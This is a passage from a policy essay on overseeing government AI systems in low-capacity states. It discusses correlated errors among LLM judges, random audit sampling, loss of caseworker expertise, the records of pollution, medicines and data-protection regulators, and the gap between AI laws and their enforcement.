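Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models fail together. They asked language models to pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared the choices with trusted ones. They then calculated the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same items. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would supply as much statistical information is

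n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. The models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Five smaller models, each run with two different prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Picking between chatbot answers differs from deciding a pension claim, so the exact figures won't carry over, but an agency has no good reason to assume its own models will be independent.

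Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues, using newer models, found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and those from different ones. Mixing leading models with smaller open ones gave more independent information, but a majority vote of three leading models was still more accurate on the main test. Using a different type of system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised model built for making judgements.

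Even a checker with an unusual design will repeat errors that come from the data, just as a caseworker will when rechecking a claim against the same faulty register. The checker is also less independent if the same company supplies both systems, because that company has a commercial interest in what the checker finds, and a change in its prices or service can affect both systems at once.

Language makes the problem worse in many poorer countries. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use language models to evaluate text in several languages, including "low-resource" ones, for which little training text exists. It finds inconsistent results, too much trust in the models' verdicts, and often too little checking by people. People are most tempted to rely on AI judges in languages with few human experts, where the judges are also least reliable.

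An agency can measure how many errors its checker shares with the main system only if it has cases with known correct answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that correct answers are usually missing in the deployments where oversight matters most. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The 1,825 files that caseworkers had decided afresh would serve this purpose. AI can help an agency apply that work to more cases, but people still have to decide the trusted examples.

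Used this way, even an imperfect checker could greatly reduce the work of correcting errors. Suppose it flagged 100,000 of the million decisions, including 30,000 of the 50,000 errors. Reviewing the flagged files would take 5,000 officer-days, a tenth of the time needed to re-check everything. The other 20,000 errors would be among the 900,000 decisions the checker had passed. Estimating the error rate in that group to within one percentage point would take a random sample of about 835 files, or 42 officer-days. Without this sample, the agency would not know whether its checker was catching most of the errors or hardly any.

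### Whether money would create the capacity

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that the lack of AI evaluation in poorer countries is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem", because people learn to do audits when someone pays for them. They report that Eticas carried out its own audits and assessments with small teams on modest budgets.

This is good evidence that outsiders can examine a system cheaply, though Eticas sells audits and has an interest in more funding for them. It is weaker evidence that funding builds capacity inside a state, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute their low costs partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new government unit would not have. They also call state capacity "the binding constraint", and note that the usefulness of a landslide warning depends on how well the state can get it to the village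 and rescue people.

These two views are compatible if funding can provide some parts of oversight faster than others. A donor can pay for an audit this year. Building a benefits office that can reopen thousands of cases takes longer, and a grant can't give that office the legal authority to reopen them. Funding therefore resolves the pessimist's concern about measurement fairly well, but does much less to resolve the concern about correction.

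### Loss of expertise

Automation may also reduce an agency's expertise over time. Caseworkers learn to judge claims by deciding them. If software takes over most of the work, new staff get less practice and experienced staff eventually leave. An agency that lost a tenth of its experienced caseworkers each year, and trained no replacements, would have fewer than half of them after seven years. By then it might have nobody who could produce the correct answers for a sample of cases.

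*Governing with AI*, a policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, warns that tools meant to strengthen public administration may over time undermine governments' ability to oversee them. According to the brief, private firms can outbid governments for people with AI skills, so knowledge of the systems builds up among suppliers, and governments have to rely on suppliers' own assessments. The brief does not measure how much skill any agency has lost.

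The brief reports that Spanish police followed the risk score of a system for gender-based violence in 95% of cases. Officers may have stopped using their own judgement, but they would also have agreed with the score often if it was usually right. Distinguishing the two would require looking at what officers did when the score was wrong. Even clear evidence of deference would not show that officers had lost the skill to disagree. Officials also do not always defer. At Penda Health, clinicians followed the AI's red warnings in full only a fifth of the time, although most of the advice was sound.

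The worry is reasonable even without good measurements, because the experience that could be lost is valuable and slow to rebuild. In Senegal, tax inspectors did better than the algorithm partly because they knew things about firms that were not in the records. An office that stopped sending inspectors out would gradually lose that knowledge and have less to train its next algorithm on.

One precaution is to keep sending some cases to people. If the agency with a million decisions had officers decide a random 2% without seeing the software's answer, they would handle 20,000 files a year, which is about 1,000 officer-days or the work of five people. This would keep a small team practised at deciding cases and give the agency a steady supply of independent answers to test the software against. The sample would include about 400 files from a group making up 2% of cases, instead of 37. Assigning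 five caseworkers to this would be a burden for an agency with a large backlog, but a small one compared with the 230 that full checking would take.

### Failures that stay out of sight

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that an efficient digital administration can absorb complaints and errors internally, so that they never become public. Niu therefore questions whether strong administrations know when their systems fail, as the pessimistic argument suggests they should. The title refers to imperial China, where officials who controlled which documents reached the emperor could hold more real power than he did.

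Niu tested the idea on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, using a United Nations index of online government services and a public database of AI incidents. When a country's services became more digital, the database was less likely to contain any AI incident from that country in the following year. The main estimate uses 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a result that is significant at that level, but it uses only six of the countries. Niu found no clear link between digital services and the number of incidents per person.

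The result could mean that more digital governments were safer or that they were better at hiding failures, and Niu acknowledges that the data can't distinguish the two. The study also includes no poor countries. Errors in a weak administration can be missing from the incident database too, if few journalists or campaign groups are looking and officials refuse requests for information, as Brazil's government did over the INSS's software. So a short list of known failures is poor evidence that a government's AI is working. Officers who read a random sample of files will find errors whether or not anyone has complained.

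## How earlier regulators fared in low-capacity states

Reading a sample of files takes little work, but someone has to set up the team that reads them, keep paying for it and act on what it finds. Governments in poorer countries have decades of experience with bodies that do similar work, checking factories, medicines and companies that hold personal data. Many of these bodies have achieved little despite good laws. *Building State Capability* reports that Uganda's anti-corruption laws once scored 99 out of 100 in a rating, but that the country also had the largest rated gap between law and practice.

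### How an institution can fail and survive

In Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock's explanation, a public organisation needs money and staff to survive, and it gets them as long as whoever controls those resources regards it as legitimate. It can gain that legitimacy by producing results, or by copying the laws, organisation charts and procedures of organisations that produce results elsewhere. Such copying is called isomorphic mimicry.

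Donors often reward the copying. They have to show progress within a few years, and Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, argue that donors find it easier to count money spent, training sessions held and reforms adopted than to show that a service improved. Countries such as Liberia and Afghanistan passed laws requiring competitive bidding for public contracts, and such laws brought new loans, progress towards debt relief and better governance scores. Ministers also gain, as they did in Mozambique, where a new budget system won them praise abroad. One assessment ranked the system above every other in Africa except those of South Africa and Mauritius. On that assessment's scale, the laws and formal systems averaged a B, but their use in practice averaged a C. Officials in the spending ministries complained that nobody had asked them what sort of system they needed.

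A regulator that fails in this way rarely faces consequences. A restaurant that serves bad food loses customers and closes, but a country has only one pollution regulator, which gets its budget through politics. It usually has many goals and no agreed measure of success, so nobody can easily prove that it is failing. If the failure becomes obvious, the usual responses are a better policy, more training, a separate donor-run project or more money. These can all be sensible and still not fix the underlying problem. In the mid-1990s, researchers found 48% of teachers absent in rural schools in several Indian states. The government launched a national programme in 2001 that paid for buildings, more teachers and more training. When the researchers went back in 2008, enrolment had risen and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for absence was still 48%.

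The trap lasts because people adapt to it. Staff learn that following procedure is safer than trying something new. Reformers can't show that their changes helped, because the agency doesn't measure results. Their reforms often end when they move to another post.

Pritchett and colleagues tried to estimate how slowly weak states have been improving. They rescaled a rating of government effectiveness so that Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 sixty years after independence, so even if it had started at 1, it had gained 0.025 points a year. At that rate, it would need

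(10 − 2.5) / 0.025 = 300 years

to reach Singapore's level. On the average of three ratings, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years. These numbers are very rough (the three ratings gave Haiti 583, 640 and 4,080 years), and past progress may be a poor guide to the future. Still, a government that is buying AI this year shouldn't count on the whole state becoming more capable in time to oversee it.

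### Asking too much too soon

Copying an institution does more damage when the government also gives the copy the full workload of the original. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this premature load bearing. Several Indian states copied laws that had set up independent electricity regulators elsewhere. The new regulators were supposed to set tariffs high enough to cover costs. They had none of the professional norms or experience that had helped the original regulators resist political pressure, and they gave in to it.

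Stricter rules can also make officials more willing to break them. The higher a customs tariff is, the more an importer will pay in bribes to avoid it. In Kenya and Pakistan, the rate that customs collected rose with the official rate, but stopped rising once the official rate reached about 60%.

*The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett 2019) describes a similar pattern in construction permits. In Sudan in 2014, a firm that followed the law would have waited 270 days for a permit. Of 108 firms that had obtained one, 101 got it in under 15 days, and the median wait was five days. Pritchett thinks most of these quick permits came from private deals with officials. Across the least capable states, longer legal waits were associated with a larger share of quick permits, 10 percentage points larger on one estimate. This correlation between countries can't establish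 that strict rules caused the deals. The World Bank also later discontinued the index behind the legal waiting times because of irregularities in its data, though a gap like Sudan's is too large to be explained by measurement error.

Few people push to close such gaps. As Pritchett points out, a firm can get its own deal more easily than it can change the law, campaigners don't want to weaken a law they fought for, and politicians benefit from being able to choose whom to enforce it against.

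### Signs that a regulator works

Almost every new regulator has an office and a legal mandate before it has results, so an agency that only imitates a working regulator can at first look like a promising young one. Any later failure is also easy to label as mimicry. The theory is therefore most useful when outsiders can check whether an agency is doing its job, and a few figures make that easier.

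| Figure to ask for | What it shows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened and closed | Whether staff use their powers | Staff can raise it by picking easy cases |
| Penalties collected, as a share of those imposed | Whether offenders can ignore the regulator | It looks good if the regulator fines only small firms |
| Decisions reversed and practices changed | Whether findings have consequences | A low number may mean few errors or few complaints |
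| Harm measured independently, such as emissions or wrong refusals | Whether the problem is shrinking | It costs more, and other causes can affect it |

The independent measure of harm is the most informative, but regulators publish it least often because most would have to pay for fieldwork to get it.

### Data protection

Most governments adopting AI have a data protection law or are preparing one, and the authority that enforces it is often the closest thing they have to an AI regulator. The World Bank asked these authorities whether they agreed that they had enough money to handle complaints, investigate, hire staff and run training. In low-income countries 43% strongly disagreed, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Few agencies would call their budget generous, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either figure.

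The World Bank also compared laws with practice in 53 economies, using regulators' own answers. Legal frameworks were often sound, but in every income group, implementation and enforcement fell below the minimum the World Bank considers necessary. Wealth evidently does not guarantee enforcement. Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing people's data, but the company has neither paid nor deleted the data.

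India's parliament passed a data protection law in August 2023, but the government took until November 2025 to issue the rules for the board that enforces it. Authorities elsewhere have been more active, though often against small targets. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced three fines totaling about $64,000 in September 2023, against a digital lender, a nightclub and a school. Brazil's authority imposed its first fine in July 2023, charging a small telemarketing firm 14,400 reais (about $3,000).

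In 2023 Kenya also suspended a bigger company, Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises in return for cryptocurrency. TechCrunch reported from court records that the commissioner had told Worldcoin to stop in May, but it carried on. The scanning ended in August, when the interior ministry also stepped in. The commissioner had spotted the problem early but needed a more powerful part of the state to enforce the order.

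Authorities have also acted against government bodies, which is more relevant to the AI that states use themselves. South Africa's Information Regulator fined the country's justice department 5 million rand (about $270,000) in 2023 for failing to fix weak security after a cyberattack. Brazil's authority sanctioned the INSS, the social security agency, for not telling people about a breach of their data. It cannot legally fine public bodies, so it ordered the INSS to publish a notice of the offence.

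### Medicines

Medicines regulation is older and better funded, and outsiders check it more thoroughly. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators from 1 to 4 on more than 250 indicators, and its assessors look for evidence of what regulators do in practice as well as for laws. In recent counts, only about 30% of WHO member states had reached level 3, which means a stable, well-functioning system.

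A country doesn't have to be rich to have a capable medicines regulator. Tanzania was still a low-income country in 2018, when its regulator became the first in Africa to reach level 3 on the WHO's maturity scale. Ghana's followed in 2020. Medicines regulators have some advantages that an overseer of government software would lack. They can charge manufacturers for applications and inspections, and can base decisions on the work of stronger regulators abroad. Laboratory tests can also show whether a tablet contains what its label lists. In 2017, the WHO pooled tests of about 48,000 samples and estimated that around one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or falsified. There is no equivalent test for whether a pension was wrongly refused, so someone has to investigate.

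The WHO's grades also cover only the work a regulator has taken on. A capable medicines authority can still decide that clinical software is outside its remit, as Kenya's device regulator did with the tool at Penda Health.

### More inspections in Gujarat

The evidence from pollution control is better, because researchers have run randomised trials with a regulator and measured emissions. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, enforces strict limits on factory emissions. It can close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require.

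*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested the obvious remedy of paying for more inspections. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, 481 of 960 highly polluting plants received extra inspections, enough to meet the required minimum number. The board's own engineers and scientists visited each of these plants once in the first quarter of the year, with a 66% chance of another visit in each later quarter. Because the extra visits were assigned at random, officials could not steer them towards or away from particular plants.

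The trial increased enforcement activity much more than compliance. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues report that the extra visits more than doubled a plant's chances of being inspected and of being cited for breaking the limits. But the board was no more likely to catch the extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, and compliance rose only slightly, according to the final paper.

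To find out why, Duflo and colleagues studied 10,000 dealings between plants and the board. They concluded that the board saved its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters, while an ordinary violator could expect little more than a citation. The board had also been choosing its visits with some skill. The researchers estimate that half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. They also estimate that the inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, because random visits mostly reached plants that the board was never going to punish.

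Tax inspectors in Senegal also chose their targets better than the alternative did, so taking discretion away from officials can make enforcement less effective. Random samples are still useful for overseeing AI because their purpose is to measure how often software is wrong, rather than to catch offenders. Once an agency knows roughly where the errors are, it should send its few investigators there. Gujarat's board could have used both random samples and targeted investigations, since the researchers also found that it had poor information about pollution.

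Collecting a penalty doesn't ensure that it does any good. Plants in Gujarat had to lodge financial guarantees, which they forfeited for violations. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), found that the state government took almost five years to devise a scheme to spend the forfeited money on reducing air pollution.

### A pollution market in Surat

A few years later, the same board enforced a much more complicated system, a market in permits to emit particulates (the fine dust and soot that factories put into the air). Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), who helped create the market, say in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* that it was the first of its kind in the world. It covered large plants in and around Surat, mostly textile plants, that burned coal or other solid fuel. The board required 318 plants to install devices that measured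 their emissions continuously, then randomly assigned 162 to the market and left 156 under the old rules.

The board capped the total emissions of the plants in the market. Each permit allowed one kilogram of emissions, and plants received 80% of the permits free and could buy the rest at auction or from each other. Each plant also had to pay a deposit, which was 200,000 rupees for most plants and well above what they would spend on permits. If a plant emitted more than its permits allowed, the board deducted a fine of 200 rupees per excess kilogram from the deposit, and the plant had to top it up. If a plant stopped sending data, the board assigned it an emissions figure on a scale that became harsher as more data went missing, so plants didn't gain by switching off the device.

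Two plants broke the rules in the first period. One lost part of its deposit and topped it up. The other emitted 4,716 kg with permits for only 1,456 kg, and had never paid a deposit. The board ordered it to close, then let it reopen two weeks later, after it had paid its deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees, or 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 kg not covered by permits. The fine was more than ten times what permits for its emissions would have cost.

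After that, plants held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of the same plants had met the old pollution standard before the market began. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they refer to different rules and the board raised the first by granting extra permits to plants that had been idle after the COVID-19 lockdown. The comparison of emissions is stronger. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than plants outside it, and the market cut the running costs of controlling pollution by an estimated 11% for a given level of emissions.

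The monitoring devices did not achieve this alone. An earlier trial found that they had no effect on emissions, even though poor information was one of the board's main problems. Under the old rules, only a sample taken in person by an official could justify a penalty, so the board could watch a plant exceed the limit all day and still be unable to penalize it. A ministry that buys a dashboard for its AI systems could easily end up able to see problems but not act on them.

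Surat's regulator struggled with routine inspections but made a sophisticated market work. This is a weaker counterexample to premature load bearing than it first appears, because the market required less of officials in some ways and took years to introduce. A machine measured the emissions, a formula set the fine, and the board already held the money. The researchers proposed such markets to Indian regulators in 2010, a national panel drafted standards for the devices in 2013, and trading began in 2019 after workshops and practice rounds with fake money.

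The board had unusual help throughout from the people who evaluated the market, who had also designed it and sat on the committee that supervised it. Nearly all the plants already had pollution-control equipment and could comply cheaply by running it better. Monitoring costs about $5,000 per plant each year, or roughly $4.5 million for the 906 eligible plants in Surat. That is small compared with the estimated health benefits, but few agencies overseeing software could spend as much.

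The board kept going after the trial, which is a good sign. It brought the comparison plants into the market in 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad in 2023. The SciDev.Net article *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* quotes a more cautious analyst, Ganesan, as saying that cap-and-trade may take years to make an appreciable difference in India.

### Nigeria and Meta

Regulators in poorer countries have also won cases against some of the world's largest companies. In July 2024, Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million after a 38-month joint investigation with the data protection authority. The commission concluded that Meta had used Nigerians' data without proper consent and had given them less control over it than Europeans had.

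Meta appealed, but a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025 and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. In court papers, Meta warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria because of the regulators' demands. It kept them running, and in October 2025 it settled a separate case with the data protection commission, which had fined it $32.8 million.

The tribunal's ruling shows that the commission could build a case strong enough to survive an appeal by a company with far more lawyers. The size of the fine doesn't show whether Nigerians gained more control over their data. Nigeria also had an advantage that many low-capacity states lack. It has more than 200 million people, so Meta would have lost a large market by leaving. The same threat to leave would worry the government of a country of two million much more.

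The Philippines also had leverage because it could cut off a company's access to users there. The World Bank reports that in January 2026 the government blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, over its association with nonconsensual sexual images. It lifted the block five days later, after xAI improved its safeguards. Italy had much less leverage over Clearview, which could ignore the fine without losing Italian customers.

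### What separated the regulators that worked

The same board ran both the inspection trial and the Surat market, so general state capacity explains little of the difference between them. Closing a plant had been too drastic for most cases, so most plants had little to fear from the board's power to do it. The market gave the board continuous measurements that could justify a fine, and fines small enough to impose on ordinary violators. In Surat, the board reserved closure for the one plant that refused to pay a deposit.

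The effective regulators also had leverage over the people they regulated that didn't depend on an offender's willingness to pay. Surat's board held deposits from those it regulated, and Nigeria and the Philippines controlled access to users. Kenya's commissioner got Worldcoin to comply once the interior ministry backed it.

Money and time also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. The Nigerian investigation lasted more than three years and the Surat market took nine years to prepare, both longer than many donor projects last. The World Bank recommends giving regulators multi-year budgets, partly to protect them from changes in political will. Such budgets would help an agency finish a long case, but more money alone could pay for visits like the extra ones in Gujarat.

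A regulator has less leverage over a ministry than over a company. It can't threaten to shut a benefits agency out of the country, and a fine only moves public money from one account to another. Deadlines and public orders from a body the ministry answers to may work better. Brazil's data protection authority could make the INSS, the social security agency, publish a notice about its offence, while the TCU, the federal audit court that reports to Congress, could set the agency a deadline for changing how it treats claimants.

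## How far AI rules are carried out

Governments are writing rules for AI quickly. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) counted 197 new laws, strategies, guidelines and similar documents between November 2023 and September 2025, of which 150 were non-binding. Their index covers 135 countries and is meant to measure whether governments carry out such rules as well as adopt them.

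### How the index counts implementation

The index divides AI policy into 17 topics, such as children's rights, transparency and public procurement. For each topic, a researcher in each country looked for an official framework, which could be a law, policy, strategy or guideline, and for any government action on the same topic, such as an oversight body, an audit, a budget line, a training course or a publicity campaign. Adams and colleagues record an implementation gap only if a framework exists and the researcher found no matching action.

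Researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had a framework on a topic. The figure was 66% in developed countries (the index's "Global North") and 45% in developing ones (its "Global South"). Countries had frameworks on 42% of the topics on average, so about 23% of topics (0.42 × 0.55) had both a framework and evidence of implementation.

Even that overstates how far the rules are carried out, since a single workshop is enough to count. Of the 104 countries with at least one framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops, 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. (Adams and colleagues give the last two figures as 29 and 25 elsewhere in their report.) Training helps, but it doesn't give an official the authority to order a benefits agency to correct its mistakes.

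Training is also easier to fund. Vilas Dhar, who runs a foundation that funds AI projects, concedes in a foreword to the index that advocates and funders have favoured curricula, conferences and literacy campaigns because these are measurable, fundable and less contested. Pritchett and colleagues made much the same complaint about the donors behind earlier governance reforms.

Governments did least about their own AI systems. Only 18% of countries had a framework for disclosing the algorithms that government uses, and no African country did. Adams and colleagues say these 18% require disclosure, but the figure includes non-binding documents, so probably fewer countries make disclosure a legal duty. Transparency of AI in general was the most common of the 17 topics, with frameworks in 58% of countries. In 60% of those countries, researchers found no sign that the government had acted on its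 framework.

### What public evidence misses

An index built from public documents can rate a country too high or too low. Brazil ranks 11th of the 135 countries, and its score for AI in public services is higher than Germany's or the United Kingdom's. Adams and colleagues praise it partly for a government handbook that calls for disclosure of public AI systems. Yet in the same period the INSS, Brazil's social security agency, had no routine for finding wrong refusals. The national score doesn't capture this because the researchers looked for what governments had published about AI and did not examine individual systems.

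Togo, by contrast, scores 1.8 out of 100 for AI policy. Libya, which is split between rival governments, scores 32. Yet the researchers who worked on Togo's Novissi programme measured how many poor people its algorithm missed, which few governments with an AI strategy have done for their own systems. The evaluation took place too early to count in the index, and outsiders did much of the work, but it was real oversight and did not depend on an AI framework.

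Several of the texts that Adams and colleagues present as examples were no more than two months old when the study's evidence period ended on 30 September 2025. The Kyrgyz Republic's digital code dates from 31 July, Peru's AI regulation from 9 September, and Colombia's directive on disclosing state algorithms from 30 September itself. These texts may work well, but nobody could have known that when the researchers assessed them.

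The index's measure of binding rules has a similar weakness. It records 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules on a topic, and the European Union's AI Act accounts for 51 of them. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

Public evidence is weakest on the uses of AI that governments would rather hide. Adams and colleagues found credible reports that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that posed an unacceptable risk to rights, such as mass facial recognition. The list includes Canada, the Netherlands and Uruguay but not Turkmenistan. The researchers acknowledge that open countries may look worse because journalists and campaigners there can find and report misuse.

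Asking officials directly avoids some of these problems. In the World Bank's survey of digital agencies, more than half of the respondents from low- and lower-middle-income economies had no way of evaluating how well government AI performed. About 80% had at most basic monitoring, which tracked the rollout and how much people used the system. The INSS's tally of automatic decisions would probably count as basic monitoring. Since the governments that answered may be the better organised ones, monitoring across poorer countries is probably no better than the survey suggests.

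### Four countries, from text to practice

Peru has gone furthest in legislating on AI. In a commentary for Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, Smart and Montori found 79 AI bills in Latin American legislatures by January 2025, 17 of them Peruvian. Peru had also passed two AI laws. The main one, from 2023, promotes the use of AI and mentions ethics and transparency, but Smart and Montori judged that it only declares these principles. The bills were often vague. One included the rule that AI "must not lie to a human being" but did not define a lie.

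Peruvian laws often leave the details to a later regulation, and Smart and Montori warned that a long delay can reduce a law to a declaration. The AI regulation took about two years. It covers 13 of the index's 17 topics, more than any other text in the Global South, according to Adams and colleagues. It requires human review. It also requires an assessment of the effects on human rights before anyone uses AI for high-risk purposes, such as deciding access to essential services.

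That answers much of Smart and Montori's criticism of the regulation's text. On how the regulation is applied, Adams and colleagues cite its articles and a guideline on AI use inside the competition authority, but no completed assessment, inspection or penalty. The regulation is more than a year old, so Peru's government should be able to say how many assessments agencies have done and whether any changed a system.

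**Bangladesh** is at an earlier stage. Its draft AI policy, released in early 2026, proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with court-like powers. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, doubt that the state can staff all this. They expect the proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning.

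This is an informed prediction about a draft, so it isn't evidence that the policy has failed. The lack of machine-learning experts may matter less than it seems, because a ministry could lend experienced caseworkers to do much of the testing. Spreading a small staff over seven new bodies is the bigger risk, because each may have too few people to finish an investigation.

**Rwanda** approved its AI policy in April 2023 and put the cost at $76.5 million over five years. Chowdhury and Das report that it had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%, as of 2023. A low figure was to be expected in the policy's first year, so it is weak evidence of funding now. The Responsible AI Office, which was supposed to carry out the policy, had still not opened in April 2026, which is a stronger sign of slow implementation. Chowdhury and Das credit Rwanda with concentrating on a few problems, such as access to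 health care and farm productivity, and with expanding internet access from 26% of people in 2020 to 62% in 2024.

Other countries have also been slow to set up the bodies they announced. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026, and the promised office still did not exist two months later. Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an ethics council, but according to Chowdhury and Das, the country had not created one almost six years later.

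**Vietnam** passed a general AI law in December 2025, after the index's evidence period had ended, and it took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets stricter duties for riskier systems. The World Bank counts Vietnam among six economies outside the EU that have passed AI laws covering the whole economy, and found little information on enforcement of any of them. Vietnam's law has been in force for about nine months. Nigeria's regulators needed more than three years to investigate Meta, so a lack of enforcement cases in Vietnam would still be weak evidence that the law is not being enforced.

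### Rich governments have the gap too

Rich governments have not solved the problem either, so a shortage of staff and money is not its only cause. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) covers 36 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and reports that 35 of their governments were using AI.

| Practice | Governments, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Require a risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
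| Audit systems after deployment | 11 |
| Measure any effect of their AI systems | 10 |
| Offer citizens a way to give feedback or complain | 8 |
| Keep an open register of algorithms | 6 |

All 36 governments had at least one safeguard, but the OECD found that oversight bodies concentrated on guidance rather than enforcement. The figures come from governments' own answers and don't measure the quality of the audits. They also can't be compared directly with the World Bank's survey, which used different questions. Still, most of these governments could afford to audit a few systems a year, and fewer than a third of them audited any after deployment.

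The EU has struggled to carry out its own AI Act. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, but Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the 27 had formally done so. The technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were also late. In June 2026, the EU's member governments approved a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products. According to the World Bank, the missing standards, pressure from industry and worries about competitiveness all contributed to the delay.

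If a government postpones a law, people at least know which rules apply, but if it leaves the law in force and ignores it, they may wrongly believe that the law protects them.

New York City shows how a narrow, simple rule can fail in a rich place. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. Students checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used a tool the law covers. The law lets employers decide this themselves, so outsiders can't tell which ones are breaking it.

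In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Looking for a document on a website is one of the simplest forms of oversight, and students could do it. New York had trouble because the rule was badly written and the department didn't look hard enough, and neither problem is limited to poor countries.

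### Why the rules outrun the practice

One explanation is that governments copy texts written for other places, a form of isomorphic mimicry. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, makes this criticism of a bill before Colombia's House of Representatives. The bill would require impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight, but Arias Rivera finds it unclear who would do this work or how it would be funded. Smart and Montori found that many Peruvian bills relied on the EU's law and a Spanish strategy. Copying helps explain why texts are so ambitious in places with few people to apply them, but not why the EU is struggling with its own AI Act.

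Dhar favors weak bargaining power as the explanation. He thinks poorer countries have the legal skill to write binding rules but depend on foreign companies for technology they can't replace. Arias Rivera describes how this dependence could affect a small Colombian company, which may have to explain or assess a foreign model without seeing its training data or internal documents. The EU's law puts much of that burden on the company that built the system, even if that company is abroad. Colombia's bill doesn't apply as clearly to foreign providers, so the heaviest duties could fall on the businesses least able to meet them.

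Bargaining power matters a great deal when a government regulates large foreign companies, but much less when it regulates its own use of AI. A ministry doesn't need a supplier's permission to list the systems it uses, count its refusals or recheck a sample of them. Yet governments have done least on these tasks. A supplier's refusal to reveal how its model works would not explain why so few countries publish even a list of their systems.

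Adams and colleagues suggest that many governments have a reason to keep AI rules soft because they are also trying to attract investment and build local AI industries. In developing countries, 78% of the frameworks they assessed were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones. The desire for investment plausibly explains why a government would choose a guideline over a law, but it explains less well why the guideline is not carried out, particularly in a benefits agency, where private investment is not at stake.

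It is probably too early to judge how far Peru's regulation and Vietnam's law have been carried out. It is harder to say the same of Rwanda after three years, and harder still of Indonesia after almost six. The index's next edition, which will cover October 2025 to September 2027, should help if it separates bodies that have investigated something from those that have only held meetings.

All four explanations are probably partly true, but none explains well why governments in rich and poor countries alike neglect their own systems. Adams and colleagues observe that states treat AI as something to regulate in the market but not as something they must answer for themselves. A simple reason may be that disclosure and audits mostly produce bad news for ministers. If so, more money for training would do little to fix the problem, and an outside body with the power to demand figures would help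 more.

### Whether softer or different rules can do the same work

A country without an AI law may still be able to control AI through data protection law, which already applies to many systems. In 2023, according to the World Bank, Senegal's data protection commission refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition, and then limited the use of biometric data at work more generally. South Africa scores only 11 out of 100 for AI policy in the index, but its information regulator fined the justice department. Both regulators made binding decisions under laws that were not specific to AI.

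Governments don't always need a statute to bind their own agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy, requires federal departments to assess automated systems and publish information about them. Ministries also follow budget circulars that no parliament has voted on, because the finance ministry can withhold their money. A finance ministry circular requiring agencies to report their AI systems and error rates could work better than an AI law enforced by a new office with no budget.

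The index can't show whether soft rules work as well as binding ones, because developed countries, which have more binding rules and more evidence of implementation, also have more money and staff. A soft rule needs someone who will notice when an agency ignores it and can impose consequences. An ethics guideline with no reporting duty and no sponsor in a powerful ministry has no one to do either.

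Critics of copied laws still want some regulation. Arias Rivera would begin with areas where AI can do serious harm, such as health, justice, policing and public services, and would match each organisation's duties to how much control it has over the technology. Chowdhury and Das recommend one well-funded regulator with real authority, working on two or three sectors, with civil servants trained before the systems arrive. They also want government databases to be able to exchange information first. Connecting the databases could take many years, but a benefits agency can start reading a random sample of its own refusals before then.

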